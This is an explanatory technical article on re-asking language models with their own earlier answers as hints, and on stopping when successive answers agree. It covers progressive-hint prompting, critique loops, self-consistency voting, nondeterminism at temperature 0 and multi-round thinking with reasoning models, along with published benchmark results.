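# Re-asking a language model with its earlier answer, and stopping when successive answers agree

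## What it means to ask a model again and compare its answers

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. To re-ask it, a script sends the model a question, reads the answer, and sends the same question again with that answer added to the prompt. The script can repeat this any number of times, and commonly stops the first time two answers in a row match. The method needs no training, no second model and no answer key. Its appeal comes from arithmetic, where a person who works a sum twice and gets the same total has some reason to trust it. But the person can cover up the first total before trying again, whereas the model's earlier answer is part of its new prompt.

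Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give full transcripts of such loops. In one, the model has to find which of five percentage increases restores a shop's original prices after a one-day 20% discount. The first prompt included no earlier answer, and the model reasoned that prices were at 80% of the original, so they had to rise by 20%, option (B). The second prompt repeated the question and added a note that the answer was near (B). The model then wrote the original price as x and the discounted price as 0.8x, and arrived at 25%, option (C). The third prompt included both earlier answers, and the model chose (C) again. Because two successive answers matched, the loop stopped and returned 25%, which is correct.

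Another of their runs concerns a basket of 25 oranges, of which one is bad, 20% are unripe and two are sour. How many are good? The model answered 2, then 17.2, then 17.2 again. The correct answer is 17. In both later attempts, the model took 20% of the 24 oranges left after removing the bad one, instead of 20% of all 25. The number of good oranges can't be a fraction, but the loop only checks whether successive answers match, so it stopped at 17.2.

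A round is one call to the model that ends in a final answer. A hint is one of the model's own earlier answers, which the script puts into the next prompt, so a hint can be wrong. The whole procedure is a re-asking loop, and its stopping rule determines when it ends and which answer it returns. Both runs above used agreement as the stopping rule, which means that two consecutive rounds give the same final answer, apart from formatting.

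To remove those differences, the script has to find the final answer inside a paragraph of reasoning and then determine whether "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) took the first number after "The answer is" as the answer to arithmetic questions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) read the answer from a marked box and wrote rules that ignore spaces, treat units as optional, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. Without rules like these, a loop runs extra rounds because it counts "25%" and "25 percent" as a disagreement.

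### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely sampling is to pick less probable tokens. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, they keep those values at T = 1, but at T = 0.5 they are squared to 0.36 and 0.16, then rescaled to about 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the first token approaches 1, which is why researchers use "temperature 0" and "greedy decoding" to mean the same thing. Researchers tend to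 use a low temperature when they want one answer and a higher one when they want many. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used 0 for a single guess at each problem and 0.7 for a hundred guesses.

One different token early in a response can change the whole solution, since every later token depends on it. This matters most when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to do this by putting a few examples in the prompt with every step worked out. In one test question, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After an example that gave only the answer, the model answered 27. After the same example with its working shown, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

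Such chains go wrong easily, though the errors are often small. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from one model, 46% were almost correct, with a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. Cobbe and colleagues had already observed that the models of the day, which wrote from left to right, had no mechanism for correcting an error after writing it. A new round at least lets the model start the solution again. This argument for re-asking is weaker for today's reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain before the final answer, because they often go back over a step within a single round.

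An answer can change between rounds because of chance or because the prompt changed. At any temperature above 0, chance alone can change it. At temperature 0, the same prompt should produce the same text, although hosted models do not always do this in practice, but round 2 uses a different prompt from round 1. Zheng and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 0, where any change has to come from the prompt, either from the hint itself or from the worked examples, which they rewrote to include hints.

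### Three procedures that are easy to confuse

In the re-asking loop, the model answers the question again with its earlier answer in the prompt, but without instructions to find fault with it. If x is the question, the first answer y₁ comes from the distribution p(y | x) and the second from p(y | x, y₁).

A critique loop adds a step before the model answers again. One prompt asks it to criticize its first answer, and another asks for a new answer in light of that criticism. *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) uses "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer" for the first prompt and "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer" for the second. Both are worded as if the first answer must have problems, although it may well be correct.

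*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where critiquing and revising an answer worked. A host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. The bags cost $2 each. The model first answered $18 because it removed the absent guests twice, first by reducing 16 to 12 and then by multiplying 12 by 0.75. Its critique was muddled about the error but arrived at 12 bags, and the revision gave the correct $24. One revision of this kind takes three calls in total, while re-asking takes two.

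Self-consistency uses no hints. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 solutions to each question independently and returned the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, this raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5% with a single greedy solution to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do.

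If a model's wrong answers are spread over many values, a vote can succeed even when the model is usually wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Suppose the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. Forty samples will then contain about 12 copies of the right answer and at most about four of any one wrong answer. If the wrong answers are concentrated on one value instead, the vote returns that value, and taking more samples makes this more likely.

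Voting and re-asking both treat matching answers as a good sign, but the statistics of voting don't carry over to re-asking. Votes are produced separately, without access to one another. When a model is re-asked, it sees its earlier answer and may repeat it for that reason, so a match between rounds is weaker evidence than a match between votes.

### Where the feedback comes from

Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision in which the model relies only on its own abilities, with no outside information about whether its answer was right. A re-asking loop that stops on agreement is an example. Revision with external feedback gives the model information it lacked on the first attempt. For instance, a program can run the model's code against unit tests and paste the error message into the next prompt, or a calculator or search engine can check a claim.

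Some experiments bring in outside information less visibly, through the stopping rule. In their reasoning experiments, Kim and colleagues allowed up to two critique loops and stopped as soon as the answer matched the oracle label, which is the known correct answer to a test question. Such a loop never revises a correct answer, so it cannot make a correct answer wrong.

Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-3.5 on a set of five-option questions, and accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Hardly any of this gain requires a model that can find its own mistakes. The first answer was wrong on 24.2% of the questions, and a program that tried two of the four remaining options at random would correct half of these, raising accuracy to 87.9%. Without the labels, the same procedure lowered accuracy. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their loop without labels only equalled plain prompting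 on half of the benchmarks and did worse on the others.

Agreement is an attractive stopping signal because it can be checked without labels, and people asking a real question don't already have the correct answer.

### The usual test questions

Five sets of questions with known answers come up again and again in this research.

- GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
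- MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
- AIME is a three-hour American competition paper from the MAA (Mathematical Association of America), with 15 hard questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
- GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only questions that both expert checkers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong.
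- CommonSenseQA, which Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, built with crowd workers, has 12,247 five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

The answer format matters more for agreement than for accuracy. Two blind guesses match one time in five on CommonSenseQA and one time in four on GPQA-Diamond, but only one time in a thousand on AIME. Models do not guess blindly, so these figures are only a floor for comparison, but answers clearly match more easily on multiple-choice questions. Difficulty also matters. GPT-4 already scored about 95% on GSM8K in 2023, which left few wrong answers for a second round to correct.

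### Origins in 2023

The modern versions of these loops date from a few weeks in the spring of 2023. In March, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four cycles. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but on mathematics GPT-4 moved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The comments were the problem, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain on mathematics grew to more than 5 points. In the same month Kim and colleagues published their critique prompts, designed mainly for operating computer interfaces by mouse and keyboard. Zheng and colleagues followed in April with progressive-hint prompting, which dropped the critique, passed on only the answers and stopped when two matched. By October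 Huang and colleagues had questioned whether models could correct their own reasoning at all. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists Self-Refine among the ways to use extra computation on an answer, with a loop that ends after a set number of cycles or when the output converges.

Zheng and colleagues justified their stopping rule by comparing it to a person double-checking an answer. If the new answer equals the old one, they wrote, "we can have confidence that the current answer is correct". That follows only if right answers repeat more readily than wrong ones, and one of their own examples gives some reason for doubt. In it, a city has 200 pounds of carrots and gives two pounds to each of 40 restaurants, and the model has to work out how many pounds are left. With a hint of 100, the model correctly answered 120. With a hint of 0, its working ended at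 80 pounds, and it then gave 0 as the final answer. If the model had given 0 as its own answer in round 1, the two answers would have agreed and the loop would have stopped there.

Whether a stable answer deserves more trust than a first answer depends largely on how often the model repeats right answers and how often it repeats wrong ones when asked again. It also depends on how many of those repeated answers are copied from the earlier answer given as a hint.

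## How the loop works: earlier answers as hints, and a stop when two match

Progressive-hint prompting gives the model its earlier answers as hints and stops when two successive answers match. Each technique can also be used alone. A script could pass on hints for a fixed number of rounds, such as five, or it could repeat the question without hints until two answers agree. When a script does both, the hints may improve the answer, but they also make a match more likely. The results Zheng and colleagues published in April 2023 show signs of both effects.

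### The algorithm step by step

The script needs two prompts. The base prompt contains a few worked examples followed by the question. The hint prompt contains the same examples, rewritten so that each example question includes a hint.

1. Send the question with the base prompt and extract the final answer, which Zheng and colleagues call the base answer.
2. Put the question into the hint prompt and add a phrase after it, such as "(Hint: The answer is near to 7)".
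3. Let the model respond. The worked solutions all begin by rehearsing their hints, so the model does the same. It writes "We know the Answer Hints: 7", adds a sentence about using them, and then works through the question from the start.
4. Extract the new answer and compare it with the one before. If the two match, return that answer and stop.
5. If they differ, add the new answer to the end of the list, so that the phrase becomes "near to 7, 11", and go back to step 2.

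The hints contain only final answers. The reasoning that led to 7 isn't included, so a mistake in that reasoning can affect the new attempt only through the number it produced.

One of the published runs needed five calls. The problem was to find how many seconds the faster of two relay teams wins by, when each team runs four legs. One team's runners each take 55 seconds. The other team's first runner takes 60 seconds, and each later runner is 3 seconds faster than the one before. The totals are 220 and 222 seconds, so the correct answer is 2. In round 1 the model found both totals but subtracted them in the wrong order and answered −2. In round 2 it got the second team's total wrong and answered 145. In round 3 it answered −2 again. In round 4 the prompt listed −2, 145 and −2 as hints, and the model answered 2. It answered 2 again in round 5, so the loop stopped.

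Zheng and colleagues tried prompts with three kinds of example. The answer-only prompt gives no working. The short-solution prompt uses the examples of Wei and colleagues, which have a few sentences of reasoning each, and the long-solution prompt uses harder questions with many more steps. The rehearsal in step 3 helped mainly with long solutions. Removing it from the long-solution prompt lowered the GSM8K accuracy of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, from 71.6% to 68.3%. With short solutions, removing it raised accuracy slightly, from 57.5% to 58.1%.

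### Why the worked examples include wrong hints

A model that answers from worked examples picks up their pattern as well as their method. If the hint in every example were the right answer, the model would learn to repeat the hint, and most loops would stop after two rounds with the base answer. If every hint were wrong, the model would learn to move away from the hint, even when it was correct. Nobody can know in advance whether a hint in a real loop will be correct, so Zheng and colleagues included both correct and incorrect hints in the examples.

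One example asks how many trees some workers planted if a grove went from 15 trees to 21. One version of it gives the correct hint, 6, and another gives two incorrect hints, 10 and 8. The worked solution in both subtracts 15 from 21 to get 6. Of the eight examples for word problems, two have only correct hints, four have only incorrect ones, and two have one of each. Wherever an example lists two hints, the second is wrong. In a real loop the last hint is the model's most recent answer, so these examples more often demonstrate rejecting that answer than keeping it.

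Zheng and colleagues then tested the choice by leaving out one kind of hint at a time. With text-davinci-003 and long solutions, accuracy on GSM8K was 67.0% without hints, 68.6% with only correct hints in the examples, 70.2% with only incorrect hints, and 71.6% with both. The case for mixing is weaker with short solutions. The figures there, in the same order, were 56.1%, 57.0%, 57.9% and 57.5%, so incorrect hints alone did best.

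Correct hints in the examples encouraged the model to give an answer that matched the hint it was given, and incorrect hints encouraged it to look for a different one. The choice of examples therefore affects how easily two rounds agree, and changing the examples could change whether the same model reaches agreement on a question.

### What the loop gained, and at what cost

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in Zheng and colleagues' main results, all at temperature 0. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

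| Model | Worked examples | Test | One round | Loop | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | answer only | GSM8K | 15.9 | 16.0 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | short solutions | GSM8K | 56.1 | 57.5 | – |
| text-davinci-003 | long solutions | GSM8K | 67.0 | 71.6 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | long solutions | GSM8K | 82.8 | 85.1 | 2.34 |
| GPT-4 | long solutions | GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.5 | 2.05 |
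| GPT-3.5 Turbo | long solutions | MATH | 34.1 | 36.5 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4 | long solutions | MATH | 50.4 | 53.9 | 2.85 |

The loop did not help when the examples showed only answers. It lowered the average score on six sets of word problems by 0.1 points for text-davinci-003 and by 0.5 points for its predecessor, text-davinci-002. This is probably because a model that writes no working has nothing to redo in the second round, so it can only repeat its answer or guess again.

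On GSM8K, the loop raised GPT-4's score with long solutions from 94.9% to 95.5%, a gain of 0.6 points, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 92% to 95.5%, where the 92% is an earlier record, not GPT-4's score without the loop. Text-davinci-003 gained 4.6 points, but it had far more errors to fix. The net gain on GSM8K was between 12% and 14% of the round 1 errors for all three models that used long solutions. On MATH it was about 7% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

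Every loop takes at least two rounds, so an average of 2.05 means that at most about 5% of the questions went to a third. On the rest, GPT-4 immediately repeated its base answer, and the loop doubled the number of calls without changing the result. The loop used nearly 1,400 extra calls to gain eight correct answers, or about 175 calls each. It was more efficient on MATH, where the 3.5-point gain amounts to about 177 of the 5,000 test problems, at roughly 52 extra calls each.

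If every loop ended with a match, the final accuracy is the share of agreed answers that were right. GPT-4's final accuracy was 95.5% on GSM8K but only 53.9% on MATH, so in that case nearly half of the MATH answers on which two rounds agreed were wrong.

Fast agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. Loops using the answer-only prompt tended to reach agreement soonest, but they were wrong on 84% of GSM8K questions. Zheng and colleagues found that loops generally took more rounds as the worked examples got better. They attributed this to better reasoning helping the model escape a wrong hint.

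Later runs on newer models gave mixed results. Pal, Chételat and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Answer Distributions for Improved Large Language Model Reasoning*, repeated the method with short solutions. On GSM8K it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo from 78.2% to 83.2%, GPT-4 Turbo from 86.4% to 91.4%, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini from 91.5% to 93.2%. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models barely improved. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 76.6% to 76.8%, and it lost 2 points on MultiArith, an easier set. Pal and colleagues suggest that weaker models follow instructions too poorly to use a hint, but the 70-billion-parameter model was not weak, scoring 93.2% without hints, and it gained only 0.1 points.

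### What happens when the hints come from a better prompt

The base answer and the later answers can come from different kinds of prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested all nine combinations with text-davinci-003, and the table below gives their GSM8K results. Each row shows where the base answer came from and how often it was right. The last three columns show the final accuracy with each kind of hint prompt.

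| Prompt in round 1 | Accuracy of round 1 | Answer-only hint prompt | Short-solution hint prompt | Long-solution hint prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 15.9 | 16.0 | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| short solutions | 56.1 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 70.6 |
| long solutions | 67.0 | 60.3 | 62.6 | 71.6 |

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude from this that better hints lead to better final answers. In the answer-only column, the model solves about 16% of the questions unaided, but 50.2% when its first hint came from the short-solution prompt. At least 34 points of that 50.2% came from questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the hint is the obvious source of those correct answers.

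A rough calculation gives an idea of how often it adopted the hint. Suppose that on each question the model either copies the base answer or answers as it would without help, and that it copies a fraction *k* of the time whether or not the hint is right. The final accuracy is then

56.1*k* + 16.0(1 − *k*) = 50.2,

which gives *k* ≈ 0.85. The same sum for hints from the long-solution prompt gives 0.87. Real behaviour is surely messier than this, and the loop can run for more than two rounds, but the two estimates are close.

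The model was not picking out the good hints. If it had kept the right ones and improved on some of the wrong ones, its accuracy would have been above the base answers' 56.1%. It was about 6 points lower, so returning the base answer without a second call would have been more accurate and used less compute.

Written working gives some protection against poor hints, but not reliably. In the top right cell, 84% of the base answers were wrong, yet the long-solution prompt still scored 65.5%, only 1.5 points less than with no hints. But on MultiArith, poor hints of the same kind lowered its score from 94.8% to 80.1%. On AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions with five options each, they lowered it from 48.8% to 35.4%.

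These figures are relevant to a money-saving idea that Zheng and colleagues suggest but did not test, which is to get the base answer from a powerful model and then re-ask a cheaper one. In their table, following a strong prompt with a weak one lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 60.3%, and following a strong model with a weak one might well do the same. Agreement between answers would be a poor safeguard, because a model that copies most of its hints will agree with most of them.

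The wording of the hint may be partly to blame. Wu, Jiang and Shen (2023), in *Get an A in Math*, object that "near to" keeps the model close to a wrong answer, and they use the opposite phrase, "The answer is likely not". To decide whether to apply that phrase to an answer, their script hides one number in the question, assumes the answer is right, and asks the model to recover the hidden number. For 2 + 3 = *y* with the answer 5, the check becomes *X* + 3 = 5, and the answer passes if the model finds *X* = 2. If the answer fails, the script adds it to a list of answers to avoid and asks the model again.

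With text-davinci-003, this method averaged 90.5% over eight sets of word problems, while progressive hints averaged 81.0%. But Wu and colleagues changed the wording, the check and the stopping rule together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the phrase contributed. They also ran progressive hints with short solutions only. On GSM8K, their method scored 73.6% and progressive hints scored 57.5%, but Zheng and colleagues had reached 71.6% with long solutions and the same model, 2 points lower than Wu and colleagues' method.

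### Combining hints with votes

A round can also consist of several samples. For example, the script draws ten solutions at temperature 0.7, takes the most common answer as that round's answer, and passes it on as the next hint. Zheng and colleagues present this as a way to vote with fewer solutions. On GSM8K with long solutions, a plain vote over 40 solutions scored 78.1%. The loop with ten solutions per round scored 78.2% and took 2.15 rounds on average, or about 21.5 solutions, which is 46% fewer.

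The loop's advantage shrinks when we compare it with a plain vote over about the same number of solutions. A plain vote over 20 solutions scored 77.7%, so the loop gained only half a percentage point, or six or seven questions. With short solutions, the loop scored lower than the plain vote, at 67.5% with about 22 solutions against 68.0% with 20. Most of the apparent saving in solutions arises because adding more solutions to a plain vote helps little after the first 20 or so.

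The hints also change the answer less often when each round takes a vote over more solutions. The loop took 2.54 rounds on average with five solutions per round and 2.03 with 40. The most common answer varies little from one set of 40 solutions to the next, so the second round nearly always gives the same answer as the first.

Pal and colleagues made a fairer comparison by matching the number of calls. They ran many separate hint loops, took a vote over the answers, and compared the result with a plain vote over 40 solutions. On GSM8K, the hint loops scored higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo (85.2% vs. 83.2%) and GPT-4 Turbo (91.1% vs. 88.5%), but slightly lower with GPT-4o-mini (93.4% vs. 93.6%). On AQuA with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they scored 5 points lower. Pal and colleagues conclude that hints alone are not enough to beat voting consistently.

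Pal and colleagues' own method also uses earlier answers as hints, but it samples a few answers first and gives each distinct one its own prompt as the only hint. It then weights each new answer by how often its hint appeared among the samples. With 40 solutions in total, this raised GSM8K accuracy to 87.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 94.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. Pal and colleagues fixed the number of solutions in these experiments, but they also describe a version that stops when the most likely answer stays the same for two rounds. This applies the two-in-a-row rule to the leading answer in a vote, so a single stray sample is less likely to trigger a stop.

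### When two answers count as the same

The stopping rule compares only final answers. Three of the runs that Zheng and colleagues published show how much it misses by ignoring the reasoning.

- A runner does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. In round 1 the model counted nine sprints and multiplied by 60. In round 2 it worked out 180 metres per session and multiplied by 3. Both rounds gave 540, which is right.
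- A flock of 20 chickens eats three cups of feed per bird each day, and has already had 15 cups and then 25. The last meal should be 20 cups. In both rounds the model worked out how many birds the earlier meals had fed, rounded 8⅓ birds down to 8, and answered 21.
- Stock A has a 0.56 chance of rising and Stock B a 0.74 chance, and the question asks for the greatest possible probability that neither rises. In round 1 the working arrived at 0.1144, and in round 2 at 0.30. Neither number was among the options. The model chose (A), 0.22, both times. The right option is (B), 0.26.

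The script stopped after two calls in all three cases. The sprint answer has the best support, since the model reached it in two different ways. In the chicken run, the second round repeated the first round's mistake. In the stock run, both rounds chose the same letter, but their calculations gave different results, and neither result matched the chosen option. A script that compared the calculated result with the chosen option would have caught this mismatch.

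Even when answers are plain numbers, the loop needs a rule for how close two must be to count as a match. Pal and colleagues rounded to three decimal places when they marked answers, because a model that writes 0.067 for 0.066666 is essentially right. A similar tolerance suits the comparison between rounds, but if it is too loose, the loop stops on two answers that really differ. In the relay run, a rule that ignored minus signs would have stopped one round earlier with the same result, but it would also treat a profit and a loss of the same size as a match.

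The hint's wording also suits multiple-choice questions poorly, because an answer can't really be "near to" option (B). Pal and colleagues suspect this is why hints did so little on AQuA in their tests, where accuracy stayed at 83.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. But in the original experiments, GPT-4's accuracy on AQuA rose from 77.5% to 79.9%, so the wording doesn't always stop hints from helping.

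Some responses contain no answer. Zheng and colleagues report that when the hint was missing, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a refusal and a request for the hint, whereas text-davinci-003 output a made-up hint of 16 and continued. If a script extracts an empty string from two refusals in a row, it will count them as a match. It should treat a missing answer as a failed round and repeat the question.

### Loops that do not settle

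Successive answers may never match. A long list of hints can also interfere, since GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes replied to more than ten hints that it could not determine the correct answer and asked for a single hint. A script therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and a rule for what to return when it reaches that limit. Wu and colleagues return the last answer.

Returning the last answer when the loop reaches its cap is awkward if the model alternates between two answers, A, B, A, B. The script then returns A if the cap is odd and B if it is even, regardless of the question. It could instead return the most common answer so far, or report that the model did not settle. Reporting that it did not settle is the most honest option when a person can look at the question.

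Alternation of this kind is easy to produce in other tasks. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. Each version came to resemble the one two steps before it. On a scale where 1 means an exact repeat every second round, six models from Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba scored between 0.60 and 0.86 on English sentences. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched prompts or models between rounds. They think it arises in tasks that a model can reverse, since a paraphrase of a paraphrase can be the original. Answering a question is not reversible in this way, so the result shows that such cycles can happen when output becomes input, but not how common they are in re-asking loops.

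Stopping when any earlier answer recurs, not just the latest one, can end the loop too early. In the relay run, this rule would have returned −2 in round 3, two rounds before the loop settled on the correct answer. When the list of hints grows each round, a return to an old answer doesn't mean that the model is stuck, because the next prompt still differs from every earlier one.

### Why one repeat is enough at temperature 0

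The situation changes if the script feeds back only the last answer, as some later loops for reasoning models do. Take temperature 0, where the same prompt should always produce the same text. The question stays fixed, so the only part of the prompt that can vary is the hint. Each new answer is then a function of the last one:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = *f*(*a*ₙ).

Suppose that two answers in a row match, so that *a*₂ = *a*₁. This means that *f*(*a*₁) = *a*₁. The prompt for round 3 contains *a*₂, which is the same as *a*₁, so *a*₃ = *f*(*a*₂) = *f*(*a*₁) = *a*₁. Every later round gives the same answer for the same reason. Later matches add no information, because they were certain after the first.

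The same reasoning applies when answers alternate. If they go A, B, A, the next prompt is identical to the one that produced B, so the loop will switch between the two forever. The script can therefore safely stop as soon as an earlier answer returns. On a question with five options, this will happen by round 6 if the model always picks one of them, since six answers can't all be different.

The argument holds only if the prompts are identical. If the script inserts the model's full response instead of the extracted answer, two rounds can agree on 21 and still produce different prompts. The same happens if one round's answer is "25%" and the next is "25 percent", unless the script puts both into one format before feeding them back. The argument also fails for the original method, whose list of earlier answers grows each round, because "near to 21, 21" is a different prompt from "near to 21".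 Above temperature 0, each round is a new random draw, so a further repeat gives some evidence of how likely the model is to stick with its answer, but no direct evidence of whether the answer is right.

In practice, even temperature 0 does not always produce identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the sums inside the model. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the article identifies this variation as the main reason the same request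 can produce different text at different times.

The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of graphics-chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy and response length varied between them when the model ran in a common 16-bit number format, but the variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which store more digits. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) warns that such differences build up over successive turns. The same can happen in a re-asking loop, because a changed answer in one round becomes a changed hint in the next.

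So a third call to a hosted model can return a new answer even though the script sent the same prompt. If it returns the same answer again, that mostly shows the rounding differences were too small to change it.

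## Re-asking reasoning models with only their last answer

The hint loops of 2023 used models that wrote a few lines of reasoning. *Think Twice* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested re-asking on five reasoning models, which already recheck many of their steps within a single round. Its method, Multi-round Thinking, repeats the question and shows the model its most recent answer without the reasoning behind it.

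### What the prompt keeps and leaves out

The second prompt is the original question plus a sentence that opens with "The assistant's previous answer is:", gives the answer between two tags, and closes with "and please re-answer". This wording doesn't imply that the answer is wrong, as critique prompts tend to, or that the right answer is close to it, as "near to" does. In round 3 the script replaces the round 1 answer with the round 2 answer, so the prompt never contains more than one earlier answer.

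Progressive-hint prompting gives the model all its earlier answers and relies on worked examples to show it how to use them. Multi-round Thinking is easier to set up because it needs no examples, but it gives the model only its last answer.

Tian and colleagues drop the reasoning to avoid what they call cognitive inertia, roughly the tendency to follow an old argument to the same mistake. Dropping it also keeps the prompt shorter. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote about 13,600 tokens per AIME question in round 1. At the lengths they measured, keeping everything would add some 32,000 tokens of earlier reasoning to the round 4 prompt. But without that reasoning, the model can't reuse a correct intermediate result or check a particular step.

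The inertia argument seems to apply to the answer as well. If seeing its old reasoning can keep a model from correcting a mistake, seeing its old answer might too. With independent sampling, the model sees neither.

### Small gains, mostly in round 2

Tian and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and averaged over 32 runs per question on AIME 2024, eight each on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems), and four on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the "Distill" models are smaller ones trained on its output.

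| Model | Round | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| | 2 | 82.0 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 1 | 80.3 | 97.2 | 65.9 | 63.0 |
| | 2 | 82.1 | 97.8 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| | 3 | 82.8 | 97.8 | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| | 4 | 83.1 | 97.7 | 68.1 | 66.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1 | 72.0 | 96.0 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| | 2 | 75.1 | 96.3 | 61.3 | 57.6 |
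| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 56.9 | 93.4 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| | 2 | 58.4 | 93.9 | 49.4 | 36.7 |
| AM-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1 | 72.8 | 96.2 | 62.3 | 58.3 |
| | 2 | 76.7 | 97.2 | 62.8 | 60.2 |

The gains are small, and the paper gives no error bars. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's gain of 2.3 points there amounts to about 22 more correct answers out of 960. The result is believable because the improvement was consistent. Scores rose in round 2 for 19 of the 20 pairs of model and test, and stayed level for the other. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1's net gain was about 11% of its round 1 errors, close to the 12–14% that progressive hints achieved on GSM8K with much weaker models. QwQ-32B's gains shrank from 1.8 points in round 2 to 0.7 in round 3 and 0.3 in round 4.

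Training the model for the task did not help. Tian and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 in the loop until it reached a verified answer, collected about 100,000 such examples, and fine-tuned the AM model on them. The fine-tuned model averaged 73.5% in round 2, compared with 74.2% without the extra training.

The same model can give quite different results with other tasks and prompts. In *RefineBench* (2025), which scores responses against checklists, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 44.8 to 34.5 over five turns of refining its own work, while that of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 53.4 to 58.6.

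### Shorter reasoning with fewer doubts

QwQ-32B wrote less in later rounds. Its average response on AIME fell from 13,566 tokens in round 1 to 9,608 in round 2, then was 8,630 and 8,655 in the next two rounds. Tian and colleagues also counted how often certain words appeared in the reasoning. Between rounds 1 and 2, the average count per response fell from 68.3 to 44.8 for "but", from 67.9 to 51.0 for "wait" and from 23.7 to 15.8 for "maybe". They conclude that the model becomes more confident and decisive.

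Shorter responses probably explain most of this drop. QwQ-32B's responses shrank by 29%, so if the counts come from that model, most words should have appeared about 29% less often. "But" and "maybe" fell by about a third and "wait" by a quarter. "Therefore", which Tian and colleagues treat as a sign of decisiveness, also fell by a third.

In their breakdown by outcome, "but" still dropped from 145.2 to 106.8 and "wait" from 131.4 to 110.8 when the model was wrong in both rounds. When it corrected an error, "wait" became more common. When it abandoned a correct answer, the response grew longer, and "wait" seems to have become more common there too. Hesitation in round 2 therefore seems to go with changing the answer, whether the change corrects an error or introduces one.

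When a model gets a question wrong twice, its second response is often shorter and less hesitant than its first, which can mislead a reader into trusting it more. If the drop in hesitation mainly reflects that the model kept its answer, it adds little evidence beyond the fact that the two answers match. The amount of hesitation does carry some information when we compare different questions, since 106.8 uses of "but" is still more than twice the round 2 average.

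### Two things the experiment did not test

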